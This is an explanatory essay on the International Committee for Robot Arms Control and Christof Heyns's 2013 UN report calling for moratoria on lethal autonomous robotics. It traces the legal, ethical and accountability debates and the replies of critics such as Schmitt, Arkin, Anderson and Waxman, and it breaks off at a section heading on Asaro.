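# ICRAC and Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics

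## How did autonomous weapons become a human-rights question at the UN before 2013?

On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and UN Special Rapporteur, asked governments to adopt national moratoria (temporary suspensions) on lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) defines these as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013), the debate that followed in the UN Human Rights Council was the first time governments gave their views on such weapons in a multilateral forum.

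Disarmament bodies normally deal with new weapons, but autonomous weapons came before a human-rights body first, mostly because of the post Heyns held and how his predecessors had used it.

### The post, the Council and the law on killing

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject or country. According to *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the UN pays rapporteurs no salary and limits their service to six years. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations, produce thematic studies and advocate publicly. Their recommendations do not bind states, but they can choose a neglected subject and bring it to governments' attention.

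UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, describes the Council as an intergovernmental body of 47 states that the General Assembly created in March 2006. The post on executions is older. On its twenty-fifth anniversary, Alston (2007) noted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that the Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, had set it up in 1982 as the first rapporteurship devoted to a theme.

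Two bodies of law govern the killings that this rapporteur examines. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies only in armed conflict. It allows fighters to kill enemy fighters, but they must distinguish combatants from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. International human rights law (IHRL) applies in both peace and war, and its rules are generally stricter, as Human Rights Watch noted in a 2014 study of autonomous weapons in policing. Outside armed conflict, officials must try less-than-lethal means first. Heyns noted that states may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency, and that arbitrary killing is unlawful in both war and peace. The use of an armed robot would therefore have to meet a stricter legal test at a border post or a demonstration than on a battlefield.

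A third set of terms comes from the military, which classifies robotic weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of deciding on and carrying out an attack. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and fires, even if by remote control, as with armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Heyns doubted that on-the-loop supervision would work in practice, because machines often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. The human would then be in effect out of the loop. He also noted that people would stay in a "wider loop" under any scheme then envisaged, since they would set the goals and switch the system on.

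### ICRAC and its mission statement

Outside the UN, four academics had read one another's papers and found that they shared a worry about military plans for armed unmanned systems. They were Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund; Peter Asaro of the New School in New York; Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield; and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. They met at Sheffield in September 2009, one of them electronically, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The four gave this account themselves in *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), where they recalled that every US roadmap for unmanned forces had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, while states had held no international discussion of them.

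In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) the founders called for an urgent discussion of an arms control regime and listed what it should consider:

- the potential of military robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
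- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on robot space weapons.

Only one of these points deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Heyns later described ICRAC in a footnote as a body formed to promote a ban on LARs, which is accurate but leaves out most of the list. The founders also used the language of arms control, writing about peace, international security and civilians in war without mentioning human rights law.

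ICRAC held a larger workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010. Altmann and colleagues put it in September, while the group's website dates the resulting statement to October. A majority of participants voted for the statement and 21 signed it, but others disagreed with the wording or with the underlying ethics and strategy. The signatories said it was "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force", and wanted at least one human to be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. They conceded that a treaty might need exceptions, such as where automation in weapons had long been customary or where it protected people from immediate threats. They also wanted limits on the number, payload and endurance of remotely operated systems.

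### From drones to robots

The executions mandate came to the subject differently, through an attack in Yemen. On 3 November 2002 a missile, allegedly from a US-controlled Predator drone, killed six men travelling in a car there. Later that month Asma Jahangir, then Special Rapporteur, asked the US government how the strike was consistent with international law. A long correspondence followed under her successor, Philip Alston, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the rapporteurs' writings on these technologies.

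Alston's *Study on targeted killings* (2010) was the mandate's fullest treatment of drones up to that point. Alston reasoned that a missile fired from a drone is no different from one fired from a helicopter, and that the legal question in each case is whether the particular use complies with IHL. He was more worried that, because drones let a state kill without risk to its own forces, officials might stretch the rules on who may be killed, and that operators thousands of miles away might develop a "Playstation" mentality. He concluded that a targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict would almost never be legal.

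Much of this reasoning also applies to autonomous weapons, which further increase the distance between the killer and the killed. One part does not, because in a drone strike a human being still decides whom to attack, so investigators have somebody to question. Just three months later, in his last report to the General Assembly, Alston took up the case of weapons that attack without a human making that decision.

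### Alston's report to the General Assembly

*Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) covered three subjects: new technology for investigating abuses, targeted killings, and robots. The section on robots opens with the complaint that the spread of lethal machines under decreasing human control raised serious concerns that were "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors", although some military lawyers, philosophers, ethicists and roboticists had begun to look at them.

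He was fairly forgiving about the reasons. Floods in Pakistan and killings in the Democratic Republic of the Congo seemed more pressing, staff and money were short, and anything resembling science fiction seemed out of place in a human-rights report. Most of the information was in military research establishments and specialist journals, and few human-rights experts had the technical knowledge to follow it. The public saw the attractions of robots more readily than the drawbacks. Rich countries were building the technology, while poorer ones would suffer many of the consequences.

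The United States went from fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 to more than 6,000 by 2008. Nearly all armed systems in use still kept a human in the loop, and the US Department of Defense expected this to continue for a significant period. But Alston gave two examples of systems that reportedly could operate without one, or were meant to gain that ability.

Since about 2007, Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns, called Sentry Tech, on watchtowers along its border with Gaza. Sensors locate a possible target and send the information to a command centre, where a soldier tracks the person and can shoot to kill. Dozens of alleged "terrorists" had been shot this way. Under future plans, the system would operate as a "closed loop", with no human involved in identifying, targeting or killing. In July 2010, South Korea began a trial of the SGR-1, an unmanned gun tower, in the demilitarised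 zone. The tower detects intruders with heat and motion sensors and pattern-recognition software, then alerts operators, who decide whether to fire.

Alston relied heavily on press reports for both systems, and his claim that the SGR-1 could also fire on its own rests on a magazine article. In 2013, Heyns still listed the South Korean robots as human-operated machines with an "automatic mode". The two examples showed that the human's remaining role could depend more on policy than on engineering, but neither was evidence that a robot had already chosen to kill somebody.

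### What worried him

Alston accepted that robots might have advantages, since they spare soldiers, need not shoot out of fear for their own survival, and could record what they do. The first problem he raised was that "autonomous" is ambiguous. It might describe a machine capable of moral reasoning, or merely one that acts without human control, as a thermometer does. The UN's own texts show this ambiguity. Alston counted Israel's Harpy, a weapon that attacks radar installations, among the systems with a human in the loop, but three years later Heyns called it an autonomous "fire-and-forget" weapon.

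Alston gave more space to responsibility. When a person operates a robot remotely and makes the final decision to use lethal force, investigators can generally tell who is responsible. As automation increases, more parties could be responsible: the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander assigned to the robot, a soldier who chose not to intervene, the manufacturer, or the government. Alston did not settle which of them should answer for an unlawful death, and he asked whether in some cases no individual should. He also noted reports that unmanned systems kept no archive of their actions, which would leave investigators with little evidence.

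Alston also raised the problem of safeguards. Soldiers in a city often struggle to tell civilians from people taking a direct part in the fighting, and the decision requires judgement in circumstances that change quickly. Alston could not see what criteria would establish that a robot was capable of making it. He also could not assume that robots would be tested carefully, because the US military had acknowledged fielding unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan without the usual reliability arrangements, in order to save soldiers' lives. He warned, too, that insurgents or terrorists might hack a lethal robot.

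Human supervision did not reassure him much either. Military planners wanted a single operator to oversee a swarm of aircraft, but he cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled just two. This is probably the report's most concrete evidence against relying on a human "on the loop", although the operators were controlling aircraft, not supervising weapons that select their own targets.

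His last concern was the decision to go to war. If governments hesitate partly because their own soldiers will die, robot armies would remove some of that hesitation, particularly against an enemy without the same technology. This concern is also first on ICRAC's list.

### How close was Alston to ICRAC?

Alston cited three of ICRAC's founders, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, among the scholars who had begun to examine the subject, and again as further reading on his list of concerns. He also cited them in the only live dispute he set out, which was over whether robots could make better ethical decisions than humans. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that they could, because they lack emotion and fear and could be programmed to obey the laws of war. Alston cited papers by all three founders for the reply that Arkin relied on unproven assumptions about how a robot can understand rules,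 and underestimated how far human values shape the way rules are applied. He did not cite Altmann, another founder, or mention ICRAC or its mission statement, which was by then eleven months old.

His conclusions were not theirs, however. ICRAC's founders wanted states to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems. Alston started from the assumption that designers could build human rights and humanitarian law into the new machines, and he wanted robots "optimized in terms of their capacity to promote more effective compliance" with both. To that end he asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives of states, authorities on human rights and humanitarian law, philosophers, scientists and developers. It was to consider requirements including these:

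- any unmanned or robotic weapon should have safety standards at least as good as those of a comparable manned system;
- its makers or users should test its reliability and performance before deployment;
- it should carry recording systems that allow investigators to examine alleged wrongful uses of force.

A weapon could meet all of these and still select its own human targets. Alston seems to have seen this, because he also suggested that the group could consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated, though he did not answer it himself.

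### What became of the expert group

The Human Rights Council had received Alston's targeted-killing study in June, but he addressed this report to the General Assembly in New York, where all UN members sit. His term ended before the Assembly's human-rights committee, the Third Committee, took up the report, so his successor, Heyns, presented it on 22 October 2010 in his first appearance before the committee. According to *Past Trends towards Increasing ‘Criminalization’ of Irregular Migration Continue*, a UN press release mostly about migrants, Heyns urged the Secretary-General to convene the group.

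Switzerland's representative suggested that engineers could create robots more ethical than humans. Heyns replied that such systems would lack the human ability for compassion, and that an automatic decision to pull the trigger "raises some red lights". At least one government had therefore raised the ethics of such machines in a UN committee before May 2013, though only in a brief exchange during a session on other topics. This slightly qualifies the claim, repeated in Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, that states first discussed these weapons internationally that month. The press was still focused on drones. Reuters' *UN urged to set up panel on ethics of robot weapons* (2010) treated the proposal as an apparent reference to US strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, though Heyns had named no country or weapon.

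The Secretary-General appears never to have convened the expert group Alston had proposed. In 2013 Heyns wrote that he was repeating and strengthening Alston's proposal, which suggests the experts had not met. Wareham wrote that no UN body had examined growing autonomy in weapons before 2013.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* quoted Alston's complaint about neglect in November 2012, but instead of taking up his proposal it called for a pre-emptive prohibition, a position much closer to ICRAC's than to Alston's. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons, and Altmann and colleagues date the start of serious discussion among governmental bodies to that point.

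## What did Heyns's report argue, and what did it ask states to do?

Heyns was already preparing his own report when Human Rights Watch called for a ban. He began in 2012 at the University of Pretoria, where he taught, by consulting roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and other international lawyers. New York University's law school arranged a meeting with American specialists that October, and the European University Institute in Florence hosted experts from other parts of the world in February 2013. In the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), Heyns said he had learned most from the military people, which he thought was perhaps surprising for someone with a human-rights background.

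The report is UN document A/HRC/23/47, dated 9 April 2013. In paragraph 33 Heyns called it "a call for pause" and explained the urgency. Little may be known about a weapon's risks before it exists, but once it does, its availability and the interests behind it may prevent anyone from controlling it. He conceded in paragraph 29 that governments able to build LARs said they did not currently envisage using them, but noted that armed forces had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacking with them.

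In paragraphs 37 to 43, Heyns added some detail to the definition of a LAR. He distinguished automatic machines, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which can work in open and changing settings. An autonomous machine's actions may therefore be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. Heyns added that "autonomous" does not imply anything like free will. He treated autonomy as a continuum, and because he doubted on-the-loop supervision, he counted a weapon as effectively a LAR whenever its supervisor cannot keep up with it (paragraph 41).

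Two of his critics, Anderson and Waxman, accepted this point in their 2013 paper *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wrote that a system believed to be automated might turn out to be effectively autonomous if its operators lacked the time, information or training to do their job. Awkwardly, the same hardware could then be a LAR with one crew and not with another.

### An easier resort to force

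Heyns first argues, in paragraphs 57 to 62, that LARs could make it easier for states to go to war. People are reluctant to go to war because they do not want to die, lose people they love or kill. In a state that has LARs, distance from the fighting could weaken all three reasons. The public might lose interest and leave the use of force as a largely financial or diplomatic question. Governments often present unmanned systems as a cheaper alternative to sending troops, but if the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to using them may be to use no force.

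Heyns himself raised the objection that, by this logic, states should not develop smart bombs either, or anything else that lowers casualties. He answered that removing the risk to soldiers differs in kind from reducing it, because where one side risks only money, it is doubtful whether "war" is still the right word. This answer is not fully convincing, because drone crews already sit out of danger, and Heyns wrote that LARs take the problems of drones and high-altitude airstrikes to their extreme, which sounds more like a difference of degree.

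Anderson and Waxman, both American law professors, rejected this argument entirely. In their view, withholding technology that protects soldiers and civilians, in the hope of restraining politicians, holds those soldiers and civilians hostage. They also thought that politics, diplomacy and the nature of the threat affect how much war there is far more than any weapon does. Heyns would presumably have pointed to paragraph 61, where he noted that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people, though neither side offered figures.

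### Could robots obey the laws of war?

Paragraphs 63 to 74 cover international humanitarian law. Heyns accepted that if LARs could not comply with it, they should be prohibited. He also reported their proponents' view that LARs should be measured against the conduct of human soldiers, "which is not always a very high standard".

Heyns discussed the case for the machines at some length. He wrote that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, prejudice or fear, and that they do not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may fire at once out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and "shoot second", firing only when fired upon. If engineers could program LARs to comply with the law better than people do, Heyns noted, states might have an obligation to use them.

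The difficulties he listed are mostly about context. Existing sensors were inadequate, and programmers would have to translate the law's loose definition of a civilian into code. A robot would struggle to recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering, or to pick out insurgents who can be identified only by their behaviour. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because the military value of a target changes from moment to moment and lawyers explain the rule with notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander".

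Heyns concluded in paragraph 74 that the answer to whether autonomous weapons could meet the legal standard is "probably less absolute" than either camp supposed. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet it, but one that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He mentioned the suggestion that commanders could at first make the proportionality judgement and leave other tasks to the machine.

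The best-known engineering proposal came from Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist whom Alston had also discussed. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype of software meant to keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. The governor checks each lethal response the robot is about to make against a set of permitted responses. If the response falls outside the set, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot does not fire. The governor must then warn the operator of the possible violation and notify the planning software, which can look for another course of action.

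A governor of this kind can block only what it recognises as forbidden. If the robot's sensors have mistaken a farmer for a fighter, the shot may well pass the check. The design therefore depends on the perception and judgement of context that Heyns doubted most. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin himself counted target discrimination, and recognising people who are out of the fight, among the "profound technological challenges" that remained. He called his work "baby-steps", tested only in simulation. He believed that robots could eventually outperform soldiers at obeying IHL in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he had wars between states in mind more than counterinsurgency.

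Two months before Heyns's report, Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, answered Human Rights Watch with a legal argument rather than an engineering one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused the organisation of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle is lawful even though somebody may shoot a civilian with it, whereas a biological weapon is unlawful even against troops. By this reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful, because a commander could use it against tanks in a remote desert with no civilians. Using it on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be illegal under existing rules.

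On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future. He proposed that people set a very conservative ceiling on civilian harm beforehand for a type of target, such as a tank, and adjust it as the campaign developed. Algorithms could refine the ceiling for the circumstances the weapon encountered on its mission. He also thought Human Rights Watch had overlooked a rule that bars an attacker from using an autonomous weapon if another available system would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

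Schmitt and Arkin both cited the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The incident is good evidence that people under stress misread accurate data, but weaker evidence for autonomy, since nobody knows whether an autonomous system would have held fire.

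Heyns and Schmitt were closer on IHL than their conclusions suggest. Both thought some uses would be lawful and others not. Schmitt therefore wanted to judge each system and each use under existing law, while Heyns thought compliance with IHL settled only part of the matter.

### Who would answer for an unlawful death?

A robot cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, so in paragraphs 75 to 81 Heyns considered which humans could be. He named programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders.

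Heyns first considered holding commanders responsible for LARs, since the law already holds them responsible for autonomous human subordinates. But a commander is liable only if he or she knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime, and then failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a LAR's programming well enough to justify criminal liability. Programmers and manufacturers might pay damages under something like strict product liability, where a victim need not prove fault. But courts had hardly tested such laws on robots, and so many people would help build a LAR that probably no one person would understand how its parts interact. Victims would also have to sue from abroad, often without the money to do so.

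Heyns concluded that if every candidate for responsibility proves inappropriate or impractical, there is a responsibility vacuum, and the use of a weapon with that effect should count as unethical and unlawful. He did not go through the remaining candidates one by one. He listed several ways to avoid a vacuum. States could assign responsibility in advance, divide it among several people, or amend the rules on command responsibility. They could also require that LARs record their operations and that the footage be reviewed after every lethal use, or put more weight on the state's own responsibility.

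Schmitt thought the accountability problem rested on a false premise, because somebody always programs the weapon and sends it out. A programmer who builds in a war crime is accountable for it. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians into a place full of them commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and superiors who ordered it or knowingly let it happen are liable too. But in all these cases, somebody knew or ought to have known. Heyns's harder case is a weapon that passed its tests and then killed civilians in a way nobody foresaw. Anderson and Waxman had a better answer to that case. They saw individual prosecution as only one way to enforce the law of war, which they thought protects people best when it binds a whole side. They would not give up a real reduction in deaths to ensure that there is always a person to blame.

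### Use by police and against a state's own people

Heyns gave only four paragraphs, 82 to 85, to killing outside armed conflict. Drones had already spread beyond recognised battlefields, and he feared that LARs would encourage states to pursue suspected terrorists wherever they were, as if the whole world were a permanent battlefield. Governments could also use LARs at home to suppress demonstrations, terrorise the population or fight "wars" against drugs, and he repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. The stricter rules of IHRL apply to police operations, and he expected LARs to have difficulty meeting them.

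This part of the report is short for a human-rights document. Heyns's critics said least about it because they wrote almost entirely about the law of armed conflict. Schmitt did reply to Human Rights Watch's version of the worry about dictators, pointing out that human emotion had also produced the horrors of Rwanda and the Balkans. That is true, but it does not address the case of a ruler whose troops would have refused to fire. In 2014 Heyns said he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement.

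### Is it wrong in itself?

In paragraphs 89 to 97, Heyns asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if LARs could comply with IHL and saved lives on average. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if the answer is yes, no level of technical performance can justify deployment. The objection also covers enemy fighters, whereas the rules of distinction and proportionality mainly protect civilians.

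His main reason, which drew partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, was that a human being should decide whether to kill and bear moral responsibility for each death. Delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation in cases where one was possible. In paragraph 94, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life.

Heyns makes a less familiar argument in paragraph 97. Soldiers sometimes behave much worse than the law demands, but sometimes they behave better and show mercy that no rule required. An army of robots built to meet the legal minimum would show neither the bad conduct nor the mercy. This is a direct reply to anyone who, like Arkin, takes the average soldier's compliance with IHL as the standard to beat.

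Anderson and Waxman observed that the moral objection stops at a principle "that one either accepts or does not accept", and they did not accept it. They thought that whether the shooter is a person or a machine matters less morally than whether it can reliably behave to the required standard. They expected people who had grown used to self-driving cars and robotic surgery to come to accept this view. Heyns had partly anticipated the comparison in paragraph 91, where he noted that surgical and rescue robots affect life and death but do not decide to kill. The disagreement has lasted. Heller (2025) was still answering critics of an earlier article on the same theme in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, and doubted that they would ever agree.

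Heyns never fully answered his own question of whether it is always wrong to let autonomous robots kill people. He came closest in the report's summary, which says that deployment "may be unacceptable" because robots should not have the power of life and death. In the conclusions, he describes this instead as a "widespread concern". His hesitation helps explain why he did not ask for a ban, as someone certain that such killing is always wrong would have done.

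### The recommendations

Heyns asked the Human Rights Council, in paragraph 113, to urge every state to adopt its own moratorium on LARs until there was an international agreement on how to deal with them. At a minimum, states would stop testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using them. He set no end date, so the moratoria would in principle continue indefinitely if states never agreed on a framework.

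Heyns's list does not include research and development. He noted in paragraph 103 that weapons treaties often restrict them, but in paragraph 49 he called the freedom of scientific study a powerful reason not to regulate them. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wanted to prohibit development as well. The UN's press release of 30 May, reproduced in Wittes (2013), *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, announced a call for a pause in "development and deployment" and left testing out of its list of activities. This made the proposal seem stricter on development and looser on testing than it was.

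In his 2013 paper, Arkin called an outright ban premature but endorsed a moratorium of the kind Heyns proposed, to make sure the technology met international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He had told campaigners they would do better to ask for a moratorium than a ban, although he found even a moratorium hard to imagine happening. He added that he would not oppose removing such weapons from the battlefield if international society decided to. Heyns's moratorium did not cover research, which probably made it easier for Arkin to agree, since he pleads with readers in the same paper not to stifle research.

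The second main proposal, in paragraph 114, was a High Level Panel, which strengthened Alston's earlier idea of an expert group. The Council would invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. They would take stock of the technology, evaluate the legal, ethical and policy issues, judge whether existing law was adequate, propose a framework, suggest how to follow it up, and publish a report within a year. Anderson and Waxman, in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban did, but strongly disagreed with giving a UN human-rights office the lead. They thought norms would have more force if they came from discussions among the states building the technology.

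Heyns also wanted states to be more open about their weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves and need not disclose the results. In paragraph 120, Heyns asks them to disclose at least the process, and to be as transparent as possible about the metrics they use to test robotic systems. This might reveal less than he hoped because, according to Schmitt, a review considers a weapon's intended use in the abstract and generally leaves out proportionality, which depends on the particular attack. Schmitt doubted that reviews would hold up the development of autonomous weapons as a class.

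The report's remaining requests are milder. It asks states to commit publicly to IHL and IHRL in all work on robotic weapons and to take part in international debate. It asks developers to adopt or strengthen codes of conduct. It asks non-governmental organisations and the Red Cross to raise awareness, help states bring their procedures into line with the law, and support the panel's work.

### Who has to prove what

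Paragraph 109 puts the onus on those who wish to deploy LARs to show that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted", and Heyns wanted considerable proof. Without a moratorium, a state may field a weapon that its own review has found lawful, and critics have to show what is wrong with it. Heyns's reason for shifting the burden, in paragraph 111, is that some steps may be hard to reverse. States that deploy the weapons and then find them dangerous may be unable to withdraw them, whereas states that wait lose some time if the weapons turn out to be harmless.

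Schmitt started from much the same lack of evidence as Heyns but reached the opposite default position. Nobody had fielded a fully autonomous weapon, so nobody could rule out that one would spare civilians, and a ban might deny commanders that option. This is a real drawback, and Heyns acknowledged in paragraph 31 that rejecting the technology altogether could mean failing to protect life. It weighs more heavily against a permanent ban than against a pause during which research continues. But a pause without an end date can become a ban in practice, and a moratorium on testing would make the proof Heyns demanded harder to produce. Simulation might provide some of that proof, though probably not enough to satisfy someone who worries about how machines behave in chaotic surroundings.

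A more basic difficulty is knowing when the burden applies. Heyns admitted in paragraph 48 that "bright lines are difficult to find". Robotics advances in small steps, the same platform can defuse a bomb or carry a gun, and a LAR combines technologies that each have other uses. In paragraph 101 he added that LARs may therefore be harder to restrict than other weapons, and that some experts would regulate intent or use instead of the technology.

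Anderson and Waxman described how the steps might go. A scout robot first alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. Later, it needs permission to fire only when the predicted civilian harm is above a set level. A state could take each step and sincerely deny that it had built a LAR. In their reply to the report, they argued that a moratorium, like a ban, has this problem, and that it would attract mainly the states with the least investment in such weapons.

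Heyns's treatment of supervisors makes the line harder to draw, because it depends on how fast and how well informed a particular operator is. It also raises the question of whether a moratorium on use would cover weapons already in service. Heyns wrote in paragraph 45 that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but in the same paragraph he listed the American Phalanx gun, which automatically engages incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy. Arkin thought that lethal autonomous systems already existed and gave the Phalanx as an example. Read strictly, a moratorium might cover some of these weapons, and paragraph 113 does not exempt them.

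A pause would be easier to apply to some of the seven activities than to others. A government can define deployment and use and forbid its own forces to do either, and a rule about them fits the experts' advice to regulate use. Production and assembly are much harder to separate from ordinary robotics. Because research would remain unrestricted, the "technology creep" that Heyns warned about in paragraph 49 could continue throughout the pause, and states might agree on a framework only when the weapons were nearly ready. He left it to the panel to decide where to draw the lines.

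## What did ICRAC's members contribute to the report, and how did they use it?

ICRAC's clearest contribution was its members' published arguments. Heyns cited three of the group's four founders in 12 of his 92 footnotes, so readers can trace what he took from them. There is much less evidence of direct advice. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that ICRAC helped to found, wrote that its members gave Heyns input on several occasions, but she did not name them. ICRAC's use of the report after publication is better documented, though mostly by the campaign itself.

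Peter Asaro appears in seven of the 12 footnotes, Noel Sharkey in three and Robert Sparrow in two. Jürgen Altmann, the physicist among the founders, does not appear. Heyns also drew on another camp, with 13 footnotes citing works that Ronald Arkin wrote or co-wrote. He cited Jutta Weber of Paderborn University on the risk that outsiders could hack LARs. A later ICRAC membership list includes her but gives no joining dates, so she may not have been a member in 2013. The list omits Heather Roff, Markus Wagner and Wendell Wallach, whom Heyns also cited, but they may have been members earlier.

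### Sharkey on what robots can perceive

Heyns cited Sharkey in paragraph 67 on the inadequacy of existing sensors, and in paragraph 71 on the worry that a rule as open-ended as proportionality might lead robots to behave in unexpected and deadly ways. The papers he cited, from 2008 and 2007, were short. Sharkey presented the arguments more fully in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012).

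Sharkey thought cameras, lasers and heat sensors might establish that something is human, but not much else. He noted that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Even with better sensors, programmers would lack a usable definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I defines one only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense to interpret a situation. Israel's Harpy can check a radar signal against a database of friendly ones, but cannot tell a radar at an air-defence site from one on top of a school.

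Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least harm once somebody has decided to attack, and the US military already had software for this. If 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might reduce the deaths among them from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which Sharkey thought was a qualitative judgement that only an accountable commander should make.

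The main objection to Sharkey's argument is that much of it depends on the state of technology. He expected robots to achieve at most limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, though he admitted that he could not rule out a surprise. Computer vision has improved much faster than that, which has weakened his point about sensors the most. The hard proportionality problem is less affected, since a sharper picture of a school does not settle how many children's lives a target is worth. But neither point counts for much against Schmitt's example of a weapon sent after tanks in an empty desert. Sharkey's argument therefore supports limits on where robots may fight better than it supports the total ban he wanted. Heyns used it in roughly this limited way, and added that humans misread situations too.

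Sharkey also criticized the language of Arkin's work. In Arkin's design, "guilt" is a single number that rises with each perceived ethical violation, and the robot stops firing when the number passes a threshold. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and feared that such words would convince politicians and generals that the machine had a moral sense. Heyns described Arkin's ethical governor without repeating this criticism. But he warned in paragraph 44 that popular culture gives robots human-like attributes and could lead governments into "misplaced trust" in them.

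### Sparrow on who could be blamed

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an artificially intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge when the aircraft does it.

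The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the user has accepted that risk. And if the machine learns from experience, the programmers may be unable to predict or control its choices. Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the machine does, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Sparrow thought punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way people found morally compelling. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of building it.

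Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but cannot fairly be blamed themselves. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Heyns cited Sparrow's paper in paragraph 80 for much the same conclusion, but he argued for it differently. Sparrow's argument concerns machines that form and revise their own beliefs and act on them. Sparrow wrote that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Heyns's LARs need no beliefs of their own, and his accountability gap comes mostly from practical obstacles, such as software that commanders cannot understand. Because Sparrow's argument would not cover many LARs, it supports Heyns less than the footnote suggests.

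Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agreed with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts it for whatever the machines do. Heyns similarly suggested that states could assign responsibility in advance. This mostly answers the complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, because the officer would know the terms. It does less for the bereaved, who Sparrow thought were entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, because somebody who accepted responsibility beforehand has no reasons to give for a particular death. Sparrow later argued, in *Robots and respect* (2016), that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged.

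### Asaro on killing without human judgement

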